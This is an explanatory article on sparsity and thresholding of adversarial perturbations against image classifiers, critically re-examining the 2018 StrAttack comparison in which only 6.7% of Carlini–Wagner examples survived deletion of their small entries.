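# Removing small entries from adversarial perturbations, and comparing attacks at equal ℓ0 norm

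## What are a perturbation's entries, its ℓ0 norm and its attack success?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An attack is an algorithm that produces adversarial examples. The difference between the altered input and the original is the adversarial perturbation, a term used in the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in the numbers making up a picture and return a label such as "goose" or "stop sign".

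Some attacks change almost every number in a picture by an amount no viewer would notice, while others change a few numbers by a lot. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, proposed an attack of the second, sparser kind and compared it with a standard dense one. When they deleted the dense attack's smallest changes so that both attacks changed equally many numbers, only 6.7% of its adversarial examples still worked. How far that result is due to the dense attack, and how far to the deletion, depends on exactly what one counts, deletes and calls a success.

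### Entries and norms

A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If x is the original list and x′ is the altered one, the perturbation δ = x′ − x is a list of the same length, and each number in it is an entry. Papers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store 256 levels, so their smallest step, one gray level, is 1/255 on this scale.

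Take a picture of just two pixels, which has six entries, and measure the changes in gray levels:

δ = (19, −2, 0, 5, 1, −3)

The support of δ is the set of positions where it is nonzero, here every position except the third. Four norms summarise its size:

- The ℓ0 norm counts the nonzero entries: 5.
- The ℓ1 norm adds up their sizes, ignoring signs: 19 + 2 + 5 + 1 + 3 = 30.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares: √(361 + 4 + 25 + 1 + 9) = √400 = 20.
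- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single size: 19.

The ℓ0 norm is the odd one out. Doubling δ doubles the other three and leaves ℓ0 at 5, which is why Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, a paper on a sparse attack of that name, call it a pseudo-norm. It gives the change of 1 the same weight as the change of 19. (Some papers count altered pixels instead of entries, and would report 2 here.)

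Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) object to that equal weighting in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that tiny changes are invisible, so a measure of sparsity should depend on how the change is distributed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) use one such measure, the effective support, in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* It is the squared ℓ1 norm divided by the squared ℓ2 norm. For the vector above it is 900/400 = 2.25, so by this measure δ behaves like a change to roughly two entries. The Hoyer measure, one of the two that Duhme and colleagues adopt, is based on the same ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2.

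One reason to limit the number of changed entries is that physical changes to a scene can affect only some of its pixels. Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, give the example of raindrops on a traffic sign that mislead a self-driving car. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, mention failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator and dirt on a windshield, and they consider it unrealistic that an attacker could slightly adjust every pixel of a scene. A very small set of changes that flips the label can also help identify the inputs the model relies on most, and may expose weaknesses that dense attacks miss.

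Sparse perturbations can still be easy to see. Pure ℓ0 attacks don't limit how much each pixel changes, so the altered pixels often have a colour quite unlike their neighbours'. Croce and Hein regard this visibility as the main drawback of these attacks. Limiting the number of changed pixels restricts how much of the image an attacker can alter, but it is a poor measure of what a viewer would notice.

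### Thresholding

Thresholding sets the small entries of a perturbation to zero and leaves the rest as they were. It comes in two forms. The first fixes a size σ and deletes every entry below it. The second fixes a number k and keeps the k largest entries, whatever their size. Applied to the same six entries:

| Perturbation | Entries | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (19, −2, 0, 5, 1, −3) | 5 | 30 | 20 | 19 |
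| Cut at σ = 4 | (19, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0) | 2 | 24 | 19.6 | 19 |
| Keep the k = 3 largest | (19, 0, 0, 5, 0, −3) | 3 | 27 | 19.9 | 19 |

The cut at 4 removes three of the five changes, but the ℓ2 norm, which measures straight-line distance, falls by less than 2%. None of the four norms involves the classifier, so they don't show whether the cut changes its output.

An entry's size here must mean its absolute value. The formula that Xu and colleagues print for removing small entries compares the signed entry with σ, which taken literally would delete every negative entry, including large ones. They presumably meant to compare the absolute value.

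A fixed k gives every image the same ℓ0 budget, which a comparison at equal ℓ0 norm requires, whereas a fixed σ can leave a different number of nonzero entries on each image. Keeping the k largest entries in magnitude also gives the perturbation closest to the original in ℓ2 distance among all those with at most k nonzero entries. However, a large entry does not necessarily have much effect on the classifier.

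Sparse attacks also remove small entries while they run. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which keeps only the largest entries after each step when it works with the ℓ0 norm. The σ-zero attack deletes entries below a cut-off at every step, and raises the cut-off whenever the current image already fools the model. This is in-loop projection, and it lets the attack make up for a deletion at the next step. Post-hoc editing thresholds a finished perturbation once, with no further steps to make up for the deletions.

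### What counts as a success

A classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest. Write Z_j(x′) for the logit of class j and y for the true class. The margin is the lead of the true class over its best rival:

m(x′) = Z_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of Z_j(x′)

If "goose" scores 7 and the runner-up "swan" scores 5, the margin is 2. An untargeted attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative, regardless of which class then scores highest. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on sparse attacks, states the same condition.

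In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class t in advance and succeeds if the highest score among all other classes minus Z_t is below zero. This is harder than an untargeted attack because every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but changing a classification from goose to swan fails if the target was ostrich. Difficulty also depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report results for the easiest wrong class for each image (best case), the hardest (worst case), and one drawn at random (average case).

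The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. When the ASR is given with a budget, as in "ASR at k = 100", a success counts only if the perturbation also has an ℓ0 norm of at most 100. Papers use different denominators. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks, divides by the whole test set, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a success with a perturbation of size zero. Shirian and colleagues divide only by the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, as do Césaire and colleagues.

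Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack flips 400 of those. The ASR is 60% by the first convention and 50% by the second. If 40 of the 400 successful perturbations still fool the model after thresholding, the survival rate among former successes is 10%. The ASR is then 5% over the correctly classified images and 24% over the whole test set, because the 200 images that needed no attack still count. These three percentages describe the same outcome, so a percentage reported after thresholding is hard to interpret without its denominator.

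### The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack

The dense attack in the 2018 comparison was the ℓ2 attack of Carlini and Wagner. It is a targeted attack, and it searches for the x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ).

The first term is the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, and it keeps the altered picture close to the original. The function f is the targeted margin with a lower limit. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the distance term. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the picture barely changes. If it is too large, the first steps move towards misclassification and do little to limit the distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that still gives a success. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, x′ stays between 0 and 1 for any w, so the optimiser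 can change w freely without producing impossible pixel values.

The floor −κ determines how far past the decision boundary the attack goes. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum as soon as the target class ties with the highest-scoring other class. Going further doesn't lower f, and the distance term still favors a smaller perturbation, so the result ends up roughly on the boundary. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target class leads by 20. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 by default and raise it when they want high-confidence examples, which are more likely to fool other networks too. A perturbation made with a large κ could in principle lose some entries and still succeed, because the target class leads by more than it needs to.

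The objective includes squared distance but not the number of nonzero entries, so it does little to push small entries to zero. Reducing the entry of 19 by one gray level lowers the squared distance by 361 − 324 = 37, while reducing the entry of 1 to zero lowers it by only 1.

With κ = 0 this is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. A fixed-budget attack instead makes the model as wrong as it can within a limit such as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, often going well past the decision boundary. Pintor and colleagues favour minimum-norm attacks for measuring robustness, because a single run gives the model's accuracy at every budget. The drawback here is that a minimum-norm attack's output has hardly any margin to lose. The attack also minimises only one norm, and the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm may have close to the largest possible ℓ0 norm.

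### Four shapes of perturbation

The choice of norm largely determines what a perturbation looks like. Near the original image, the margin changes roughly linearly with each entry, and each entry has its own slope. An attack does best to put its changes where the slopes let them reduce the margin most for a given norm.

An ℓ∞ limit restricts only the largest entry of a perturbation, so an attack can make every other entry just as large. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), does this in one step: it computes the slope of the model's loss with respect to each entry and moves every entry by ε in the direction of the slope's sign. Because the entries are all the same size, a size threshold removes all of them or none, and the k largest are not uniquely defined.

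When the attack's objective is approximated as linear, the best perturbation of a given ℓ2 norm has entries proportional to the objective's slope in each input entry. Few slopes are exactly zero, so the perturbation changes nearly every input entry, a few noticeably and most very little. The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack produces perturbations like this.

The ℓ1 norm counts each gray level of change equally wherever it falls, which favours changing the entries with the largest gradients. Shirian and colleagues point out, though, that an ℓ1 limit restricts only the total change, not how it is distributed. An ℓ0 limit restricts only the number of changed entries, not the size of each change, so attacks tend to push the chosen entries to their extremes. An early example is the saliency-map attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which picks influential inputs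 under an explicit cap on how many it may change. Carlini and Wagner also built an ℓ0 attack, which starts from all pixels and discards the unimportant ones.

A group-sparse attack confines its changes to a few patches of neighbouring pixels. Xu and colleagues divide the image into small squares and add a penalty equal to the sum of the squares' ℓ2 norms. Their algorithm shrinks all the entries in a square by the same factor, and sets the whole square to zero if its norm is below a cut-off. The two pixels of the earlier example can be treated as two groups, (19, −2, 0) and (5, 1, −3), with norms of about 19.1 and 5.9. With a cut-off of 6, the first group shrinks to about (13, −1.4, 0) and the second becomes zero. The −2 is reduced but not removed because it is in the same group as the 19, while the 5, which both kinds of thresholding kept, is removed.

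## What happened when small entries were removed from a standard attack?

Xu and colleagues presented their group-sparse attack, StrAttack (short for "structured attack"), at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019. It is the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack with an extra penalty that leaves most blocks of the image unchanged. The paper describes the thresholding test in only two sentences. To judge the test, readers need to know how StrAttack handles its own small entries.

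### How StrAttack empties blocks

For an image x and a target class t, StrAttack minimises

f(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ · Σ ‖δ_G‖₂, summed over all blocks G,

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1 and every entry of δ no larger than a limit ε. Here f is the Carlini–Wagner targeted loss with its constant c included, δ_G is the part of the perturbation inside block G, and γ and τ are weights. Without the last term and the limit ε, this is the Carlini–Wagner objective again.

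Whole blocks vanish because the last term adds up their ℓ2 norms without squaring them. A squared penalty hardly affects changes that are already small. The unsquared penalty falls by the same amount whether a block's norm drops from 1.00 to 0.99 or from 0.02 to 0.01, so it keeps shrinking weak blocks until they reach zero.

To solve the problem, Xu and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM. It gives each part of the objective its own copy of the perturbation and gradually forces the copies to agree. One copy follows the classifier's gradient, and the others handle the squared distance, the pixel limits and the group penalty. In each round, the copy for the group penalty starts from a proposed block v and looks for the block y that minimises

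τ‖y‖₂ + (ρ/2)‖y − v‖₂²,

where ρ sets how strongly the method ties the copies together. Among all blocks of a given length, the one closest to v points in the same direction as v, so only the length s of y remains to be chosen. The expression becomes τs + (ρ/2)(s − ‖v‖₂)², which is smallest at s = ‖v‖₂ − τ/ρ. If that number is negative, the best available length is zero. The result is

y = max(0, 1 − τ/(ρ‖v‖₂)) · v.

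This rule is block soft-thresholding, and τ/ρ is the cut-off below which a block becomes zero.

The method repeats this step in every round, and the other copies adjust to it in the next. Once the method has converged, the empty blocks are those where the gradient of f over the block has an ℓ2 norm of at most τ, except where the pixel limits interfere. These blocks stay empty because changing them would lower the loss too little to justify the penalty. Thresholding a finished perturbation removes small entries without checking how much they lower the loss.

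StrAttack then has a refinement stage that deletes the smallest 3% of the nonzero entries, drops the group penalty, and runs the optimisation again from the first result with the deleted positions fixed at zero. Xu and colleagues applied this stage in all their experiments and report that it succeeded for 73% of the perturbations.

### The experiment

All the attacks were targeted. Xu and colleagues tested them on three datasets: MNIST (small grayscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They took 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and aimed each image at all nine wrong classes, which gave 9,000 adversarial examples per attack on each dataset. On ImageNet they used 100 images with nine random targets each, which gave 900. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers were small convolutional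 networks with accuracies of 99.5% and 80%, and the ImageNet classifier was Inception v3, a standard pre-trained network. The blocks measured 2 × 2 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 13 × 13 on ImageNet.

The table below gives their averages for randomly chosen targets, where both attacks succeeded every time. The last column is calculated from the others by dividing the ℓ1 norm by the ℓ0 norm and converting the result to gray levels.

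| Dataset | Attack | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Mean size of a nonzero entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 493.4 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.528 | 11.0 |
| MNIST | StrAttack | 119.4 | 18.05 | 2.16 | 0.470 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 487 | 7.13 | 0.353 | 0.050 | 3.73 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 | 0.19 |
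| ImageNet | StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 | 0.74 |

On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed about 98% of the 268,203 numbers in an image. The mean change was 198/263,140 of the full range, or about 0.19 gray levels, so small that saving the image in an ordinary file format would round many of the changes away. StrAttack's mean change was about four times as large, at 0.74 gray levels. Both means are ratios of averages, so they only roughly describe a typical perturbation.

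StrAttack changed about 24% as many entries as the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, 16% as many on CIFAR-10 and 20% as many on ImageNet. Reducing a Carlini–Wagner perturbation to the same ℓ0 norm therefore means deleting roughly four-fifths of its changed entries. When Xu and colleagues deleted the smallest ones by thresholding, 6.7% of the adversarial examples still worked.

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists StrAttack among earlier group-sparse attacks that either had a low success rate or did not always produce structured perturbations. The paper proposes a competing method, but its assessment is still a reason not to assume that the 100% success rates in the table carry over to other models.

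### Missing details

Xu and colleagues don't say which dataset the 6.7% comes from. It could be 603 of the 9,000 examples on MNIST or CIFAR-10, 60 of the 900 on ImageNet, or a figure pooled across datasets.

The choice matters because thresholding removes a much larger share of the perturbation on some datasets than on others. A perturbation with k nonzero entries and an ℓ2 norm of L can have an ℓ1 norm of at most √k · L, and thresholding can't raise the ℓ2 norm. With the CIFAR-10 averages, the 487 surviving entries can therefore have an ℓ1 norm of at most √487 × 0.347 ≈ 7.7, compared with 12.1 originally, so thresholding must remove at least 37% of the ℓ1 norm. The same calculation gives at least 22% on ImageNet but only about 3% on MNIST. The true losses are probably larger, and the averages don't show differences between images. Still, a survival rate of 6.7% would be more surprising on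 MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

It is also unclear whether the ℓ0 norms matched on each image or only on average. On CIFAR-10, StrAttack's ℓ0 norm averaged 264 for the easiest wrong class to target and 772 for the hardest. If every Carlini–Wagner perturbation was limited to the overall average of 487, those aimed at hard targets kept far fewer entries than StrAttack used for the same targets. Matching the norms on each image would avoid this problem.

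Xu and colleagues also call the surviving examples "valid" without defining the word. The attacks were targeted, so presumably an example counted only if the network still assigned it to the target class. The untargeted survival rate could therefore be higher than 6.7%. The paper's public code doesn't settle any of this. In the repository, *StrAttack*, Xu explains how to train the models and run the attack but gives no instructions for the thresholding test.

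### Was the comparison fair?

The test did not treat the two attacks equally. StrAttack's perturbations lost the smallest 3% of their nonzero entries, about 15 on CIFAR-10, and were then refined, which gave the attack a chance to recover. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations lost about 2,470 entries, if the test used CIFAR-10, and were not refined. Xu and colleagues note that their refinement method works on the output of any attack, so they could have applied it here too. It might not have restored the lost successes, but without that run we can't tell from the 6.7% how well a Carlini–Wagner attack does when it may change only 487 entries.

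Xu and colleagues offer the 73% figure as evidence that refinement works, but it also means that 27% of StrAttack's perturbations could not lose their smallest 3% and still succeed, even after re-optimisation. Since the table shows a success rate of 100%, StrAttack presumably used the unrefined perturbation in those cases. Deleting the smallest four-fifths of StrAttack's nonzero entries too, with no second run, would have provided a control. If most of its successes had also vanished, the dense attack's collapse would be a general effect of heavy deletion rather than a weakness specific to that attack.

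The two attacks still differed in other ways when their ℓ0 norms were equal. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.679 before the cut, against 1.06 for StrAttack, and a largest entry of 0.030 against 0.075. Thresholding could only lower the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 norm further. One could equally scale down every StrAttack perturbation by 36% to match the Carlini–Wagner average. Many of them would probably stop working, because StrAttack also penalises distance, which discourages perturbations that go far beyond the decision boundary. That wouldn't show that StrAttack is weak. Each attack was good at limiting the quantity it was designed to limit, and either can look bad if its output is edited afterwards to meet a different limit.

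The mismatch is smaller on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10 the ℓ2 norms were nearly equal, at 0.347 and 0.353, so StrAttack's perturbations were sparser at about the same ℓ2 distance. On MNIST, StrAttack had the larger ℓ2 norm but the smaller ℓ∞ norm. These results are the better argument for StrAttack, and they don't depend on thresholding.

The Carlini–Wagner runs, with up to 1,000 iterations and nine binary-search steps, apparently did not always find the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10, their perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 0.347, compared with 0.328 for a version of StrAttack with overlapping blocks that Xu and colleagues also ran. The Carlini–Wagner attack's only distance term is the squared ℓ2 norm, so its perturbations should not be larger by that norm than those of an attack that also penalizes nonzero blocks. The gap is only about 5%, so it probably has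 little to do with the collapse.

The choice of comparison attacks also favoured StrAttack on sparsity. Besides the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, the main table includes only the fast gradient method and its iterative version, both of which change almost every entry on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It omits Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack. Xu and colleagues discuss the one-pixel attack, which has a very small ℓ0 norm, but exclude it because it makes very large changes to the pixels it picks. That objection is reasonable, but a comparison at equal ℓ0 norm needs at least one competing attack designed for a small ℓ0 norm.

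### What the test was meant to show

Xu and colleagues deleted the small entries to check whether they mattered, which is a narrower purpose than ranking attacks at a fixed budget. The 6.7% appears in their discussion of heat maps, which show how strongly each attack changed each block of an image. The Carlini–Wagner maps contain many faint blocks, which a viewer might dismiss as noise. Deleting the faint part is a sensible way to test this, and since most of the adversarial examples then failed, the faint part evidently mattered, at least to those particular perturbations. Re-optimising would have spoiled the test, because the remaining entries could have changed to make up for the deleted ones.

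They also make the larger claim that StrAttack's perturbations are easier to interpret. In one example, StrAttack changed the classifier's label from goose to sorrel (a kind of horse) by altering a few regions on the goose's head. To measure interpretability more systematically, they used class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that count most towards a given class. Their score is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation inside the highlighted region divided by its total ℓ2 norm. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the score averaged 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for the Carlini–Wagner attack.

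The Carlini–Wagner attack's score of 0.65 is less impressive than it sounds, because even a perturbation spread perfectly evenly would score well above zero. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, highlights the top 30% of each map. With that region, an even perturbation would score √0.3, or about 0.55. If the earlier paper used a similar region, the Carlini–Wagner attack was only modestly better than even spreading, and StrAttack was clearly better. This supports the claim about interpretability and does not depend on the 6.7% figure.

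The follow-up also tested whether the strongly changed regions are the influential ones. The researchers divided each ImageNet picture into 13 × 13 squares, removed the perturbation from one square at a time, and added the rise in the true class's score to the fall in the target's score. Across 5,000 adversarial examples, four attacks and two networks, they compared this sum with the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation in the square. The correlation was highest for StrAttack, fairly strong for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and lowest for an iterative fast gradient attack, which changes every pixel.

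So the attack's larger changes do tend to matter more when squares are compared individually. This is compatible with the collapse, because removing one weak square changes the perturbation far less than removing most of it at once. Thousands of faint entries may together decide the label even if a single faint square contributes little.

### Later deletion experiments

No later paper seems to have repeated the test exactly. The closest experiments delete entries at random instead of starting with the smallest, so they can help check whether the Carlini–Wagner attack is unusually fragile.

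In *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, deleted random parts of each finished perturbation, and added the rest to the clean image. For most attacks, they had to remove at least 60% of the perturbation before accuracy improved significantly. The Carlini–Wagner attack was more sensitive to removal, and they suggest this may be because the entries of its perturbations depend more on one another.

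Results from the paper's proposed defence suggest the same thing. The defence blacks out random squares in 20 copies of the input, classifies each copy with a network retrained to handle the gaps, and takes a vote. When each square had a one-in-three chance of being masked, accuracy on the Carlini–Wagner examples rose from 63% to 95%. Accuracy stayed at or below 76% against each of the other attacks, which included several versions of the fast gradient method and of DeepFool, another attack that looks for small perturbations. This evidence is less direct than the deletion test, because masking hides part of the picture as well as part of the perturbation, and the deletion test used a different network.

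In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) reported a perturbation that held up much better to deletion. They attacked a ResNet-152 network on 10,000 ImageNet images using the fast gradient sign method, with changes of up to 8 gray levels. The network's accuracy was 79% on clean images and 11% under attack. Deleting half of the perturbation at random made almost no difference to accuracy, and deleting 80% raised it only to 17%.

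On ImageNet, cutting a Carlini–Wagner perturbation to StrAttack's ℓ0 norm would also remove about 80% of its entries. Most of the damage survived that level of removal in Niu and colleagues' experiment, but their attack was untargeted and used a fixed budget instead of minimizing the norm. They attribute its resilience mainly to its larger distortions. Consistent with this explanation, when the attack made changes of only 1 gray level, deleting 80% of the perturbation raised accuracy to within about 30 percentage points of the clean figure.

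## Why can so many tiny changes be needed for success?

The collapse occurs even in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For such a classifier, we can calculate exactly how much each entry of a perturbation contributes. Wiyatno and colleagues note that early explanations of adversarial examples focused on the linearity of deep networks, so a linear classifier is a natural first approximation to a real network, although it leaves some effects out.

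### The smallest perturbation for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by computing w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching number in the input x. A positive result means the classifier picks the true class, so the result for the original image is the margin m. A perturbation δ changes the result to m + w·δ, and the attack reaches the decision boundary when w·δ = −m.

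Write ‖δ‖ for the ℓ2 norm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ can be no lower than −‖w‖‖δ‖, and it gets that low only when δ points in exactly the opposite direction to w. Reaching the boundary therefore takes an ℓ2 norm of at least m/‖w‖, and the one perturbation that does it with exactly that norm is

δ = −(m/‖w‖²) w.

Each entry δ_i of the perturbation is proportional to its weight w_i. It changes the margin by w_i δ_i = −m · w_i²/‖w‖², which is proportional to the square of the entry's size, so an entry one-tenth as large as another contributes one-hundredth as much.

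Now keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. The remaining entries lower the margin by ρm, where

ρ = (sum of w_i² over the kept entries) / ‖w‖².

The remaining margin is (1 − ρ)m, which is positive if any deleted entry had a nonzero weight. Deleting even one such entry therefore puts the image back on the correct side of the boundary.

Suppose the six-entry perturbation from earlier, (19, −2, 0, 5, 1, −3), is the smallest that brings "goose" and "swan" level, starting from a margin of 2. Removing the entries smaller than 4 in absolute value leaves 19 and 5. These make up 386/400 = 96.5% of the squared norm, so they produce 96.5% of the margin change. Goose still leads by 0.07, so the attack fails.

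An attack can guard against this by going past the boundary. If the target margin is −κ instead of zero, the smallest perturbation is −((m + κ)/‖w‖²) w, and the margin after deletion is m − ρ(m + κ). The attack still succeeds only if ρ is at least m/(m + κ), so the overshoot κ must be at least m(1 − ρ)/ρ.

### What happens when 80% of the entries go

If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, and we keep the largest 20% of the entries, roughly as in the 2018 comparison, the cut falls at 1.28 standard deviations. Then ρ is 0.2 + 2 × 1.28 × 0.1755 ≈ 0.65, where 0.1755 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. The average deleted entry contributes about one-seventh as much as the average kept entry, but there are four times as many deleted entries, so together they supply 35% of the margin change. The attack would need an overshoot of about 0.54m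 to succeed without them.

An attacker can bring the image back to the boundary by multiplying the kept entries by 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54. Deletion had reduced the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to √0.65 ≈ 0.81 of its original value, and the multiplication raises it to 1.24 times the original. The attacker can therefore remove 80% of the entries if a 24% larger ℓ2 norm is acceptable.

The smallest successful perturbation on a given set of positions has norm m/‖w_K‖, where w_K contains only the weights at those positions. Choosing the positions with the largest weights makes ‖w_K‖ as large as possible, so no other set of the same size allows a smaller successful perturbation. In this model, thresholding keeps the best positions, but the changes left there are too small to succeed.

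The numbers depend on how unevenly the weights are spread. The table compares weights of equal size, Gaussian weights, and weights from a Laplace distribution, which has more very small and very large values than a Gaussian. In each case, 20% of the entries remain.

| Weights | Margin change kept (ρ) | Overshoot needed | Multiplier that restores success | Resulting rise in ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
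| Equal size | 0.20 | 4.00m | 5.00 | 124% |
| Gaussian | 0.65 | 0.54m | 1.54 | 24% |
| Laplace | 0.78 | 0.28m | 1.28 | 13% |

Real Carlini–Wagner perturbations seem to be more uneven than any of these. The effective support is 64% of all entries for Gaussian values and 50% for Laplace values, while the averages from the 2018 comparison give about 40% on CIFAR-10, 32% on ImageNet and 16% on MNIST. These last three figures are rough because they are ratios of averages, but they suggest that the largest fifth of the entries held more than 78% of the squared norm. Thresholding would then have preserved most of the margin change on a linear classifier, but an attack with no overshoot would still have failed.

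The valid pixel range can prevent the repair, because a pixel that is already white cannot get brighter. On CIFAR-10, the largest Carlini–Wagner entry averaged about 9 gray levels. Multiplying it by 1.54 gives 14, and most pixels can change by that much. On MNIST, the largest entry averaged 0.53 of the full range, which would become 0.81. A mid-gray pixel can't move that far in either direction.

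Smaller budgets require larger multipliers. With Gaussian weights and only 1% of the entries kept, the multiplier is about 12, so the changes of 9 gray levels on CIFAR-10 would have to grow to more than 100. If r_i is how far entry i can change in the useful direction, a set of positions can work only if the sum of |w_i| r_i over the set is at least m. If the sum is smaller, no rescaling will help, and the attack needs other positions or more of them.

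### Do real attacks have any margin to spare?

Attacks that minimise the norm end up near the boundary on real networks too. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Walking on the Edge* that the Carlini–Wagner attack keeps moving the image after reaching the boundary. The distance term keeps pulling the image back towards the original, so with the default κ = 0 the image oscillates around the boundary.

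Rounding an image to whole gray levels is a convenient test of how much margin an adversarial example has. Like thresholding, it sets every perturbation entry smaller than half a gray level to zero, but it also rounds the remaining entries to whole levels. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) report in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* that simple rounding almost always turns an adversarial example back into a harmless image. When the fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by less than half a gray level, rounding removes the whole perturbation.

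For other attacks, Bonnet and colleagues model the perturbation as pointing in a random direction and calculate its expected size after rounding. On ImageNet-sized images, rounding shrinks the perturbation if the mean squared change per entry, measured in gray levels, is below 0.08. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations in the 2018 comparison averaged about 0.11, so under this model rounding would make them about 10% longer. Rounding could still make them fail. If their entries were Gaussian and the classifier linear, it would delete about 87% of the entries and keep only 78% of the margin change. The perturbation gets longer because entries just above half a gray level become a full gray level, which is too large a change for their weights.

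Carlini and Wagner describe rounding as much less harmful. They say that it slightly degrades their adversarial examples, and that a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time can restore them. The search never failed for any of their attacks. The two accounts are compatible if rounding moves the images just back across the decision boundary. Rounding would then undo attacks that had barely succeeded, and a few small corrections would restore them.

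Later methods use the same fact. Bonnet and colleagues use the classifier's gradient to help choose whether to round each value up or down. *DMS* (2024), a paper on attacks that must survive being saved as image files, also uses the gradient to guide rounding. Neither method needs to move a value by more than one gray level from the attack's output.

Rounding earlier also helps. Zhang and colleagues tested their own attack, which moves along the boundary to find a smaller perturbation, on ImageNet with 100 iterations. The attack always succeeded, but the average ℓ2 norm was 1.43 when they rounded only at the end and 0.32 when they rounded after every iteration. They explain that frequent rounding lets later iterations compensate for the damage it does.

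Fixed-budget attacks often change the margin by much more than they need to, which helps explain the random-deletion results. On a linear classifier, keeping a random fifth of the entries preserves a fifth of the margin change on average, however the weights are distributed. The attack then still succeeds only if the full perturbation changed the margin by about 5m or more. Niu and colleagues' sign attack with changes of 8 gray levels still fooled the network on most images after they deleted 80% of it, so the full attack presumably changed the margin by roughly that much.

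### When entries depend on one another

In a linear classifier, an entry contributes the same amount whatever the other entries are. That isn't true in a neural network, where one change can make another more or less effective. Let F(δ) be the amount by which δ lowers the margin. For small perturbations of a smooth function, a second-order expansion gives

F(δ) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g contains the slope of F for each entry. H, the Hessian matrix, records how each slope changes as each entry changes, and δᵀHδ is the sum of δ_a H_ab δ_b over all pairs of entries a and b. Now split the perturbation into the kept part δ_K and the removed part δ_R. Deleting δ_R costs the attack

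F(δ) − F(δ_K) ≈ g·δ_R + ½ δ_RᵀHδ_R + δ_KᵀHδ_R.

The first two terms are the effect the removed entries would have on their own. The last is a cross term that comes from the kept and removed entries acting together. Thresholding eliminates the cross term even though it leaves the kept entries unchanged.

Suppose the true class leads by a margin of 2. The kept entries alone lower the margin by 1.2, the removed entries alone lower it by 0.3, and together they lower it by 2, so the cross term is 0.5. After deletion the margin is 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from losing the cross term and 0.3 from losing the removed entries' own effect.

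Interaction between entries can make a collapse deeper without making it harder to repair. Suppose the margin depends on the perturbation only through the weighted sum w·δ, but nonlinearly. With Gaussian weights and 20% of the entries kept, the linear part of the effect falls to 65% of its original size and the second-order part to 0.65², or 42%. Multiplying the kept entries by 1.54 restores both parts because it restores the weighted sum.

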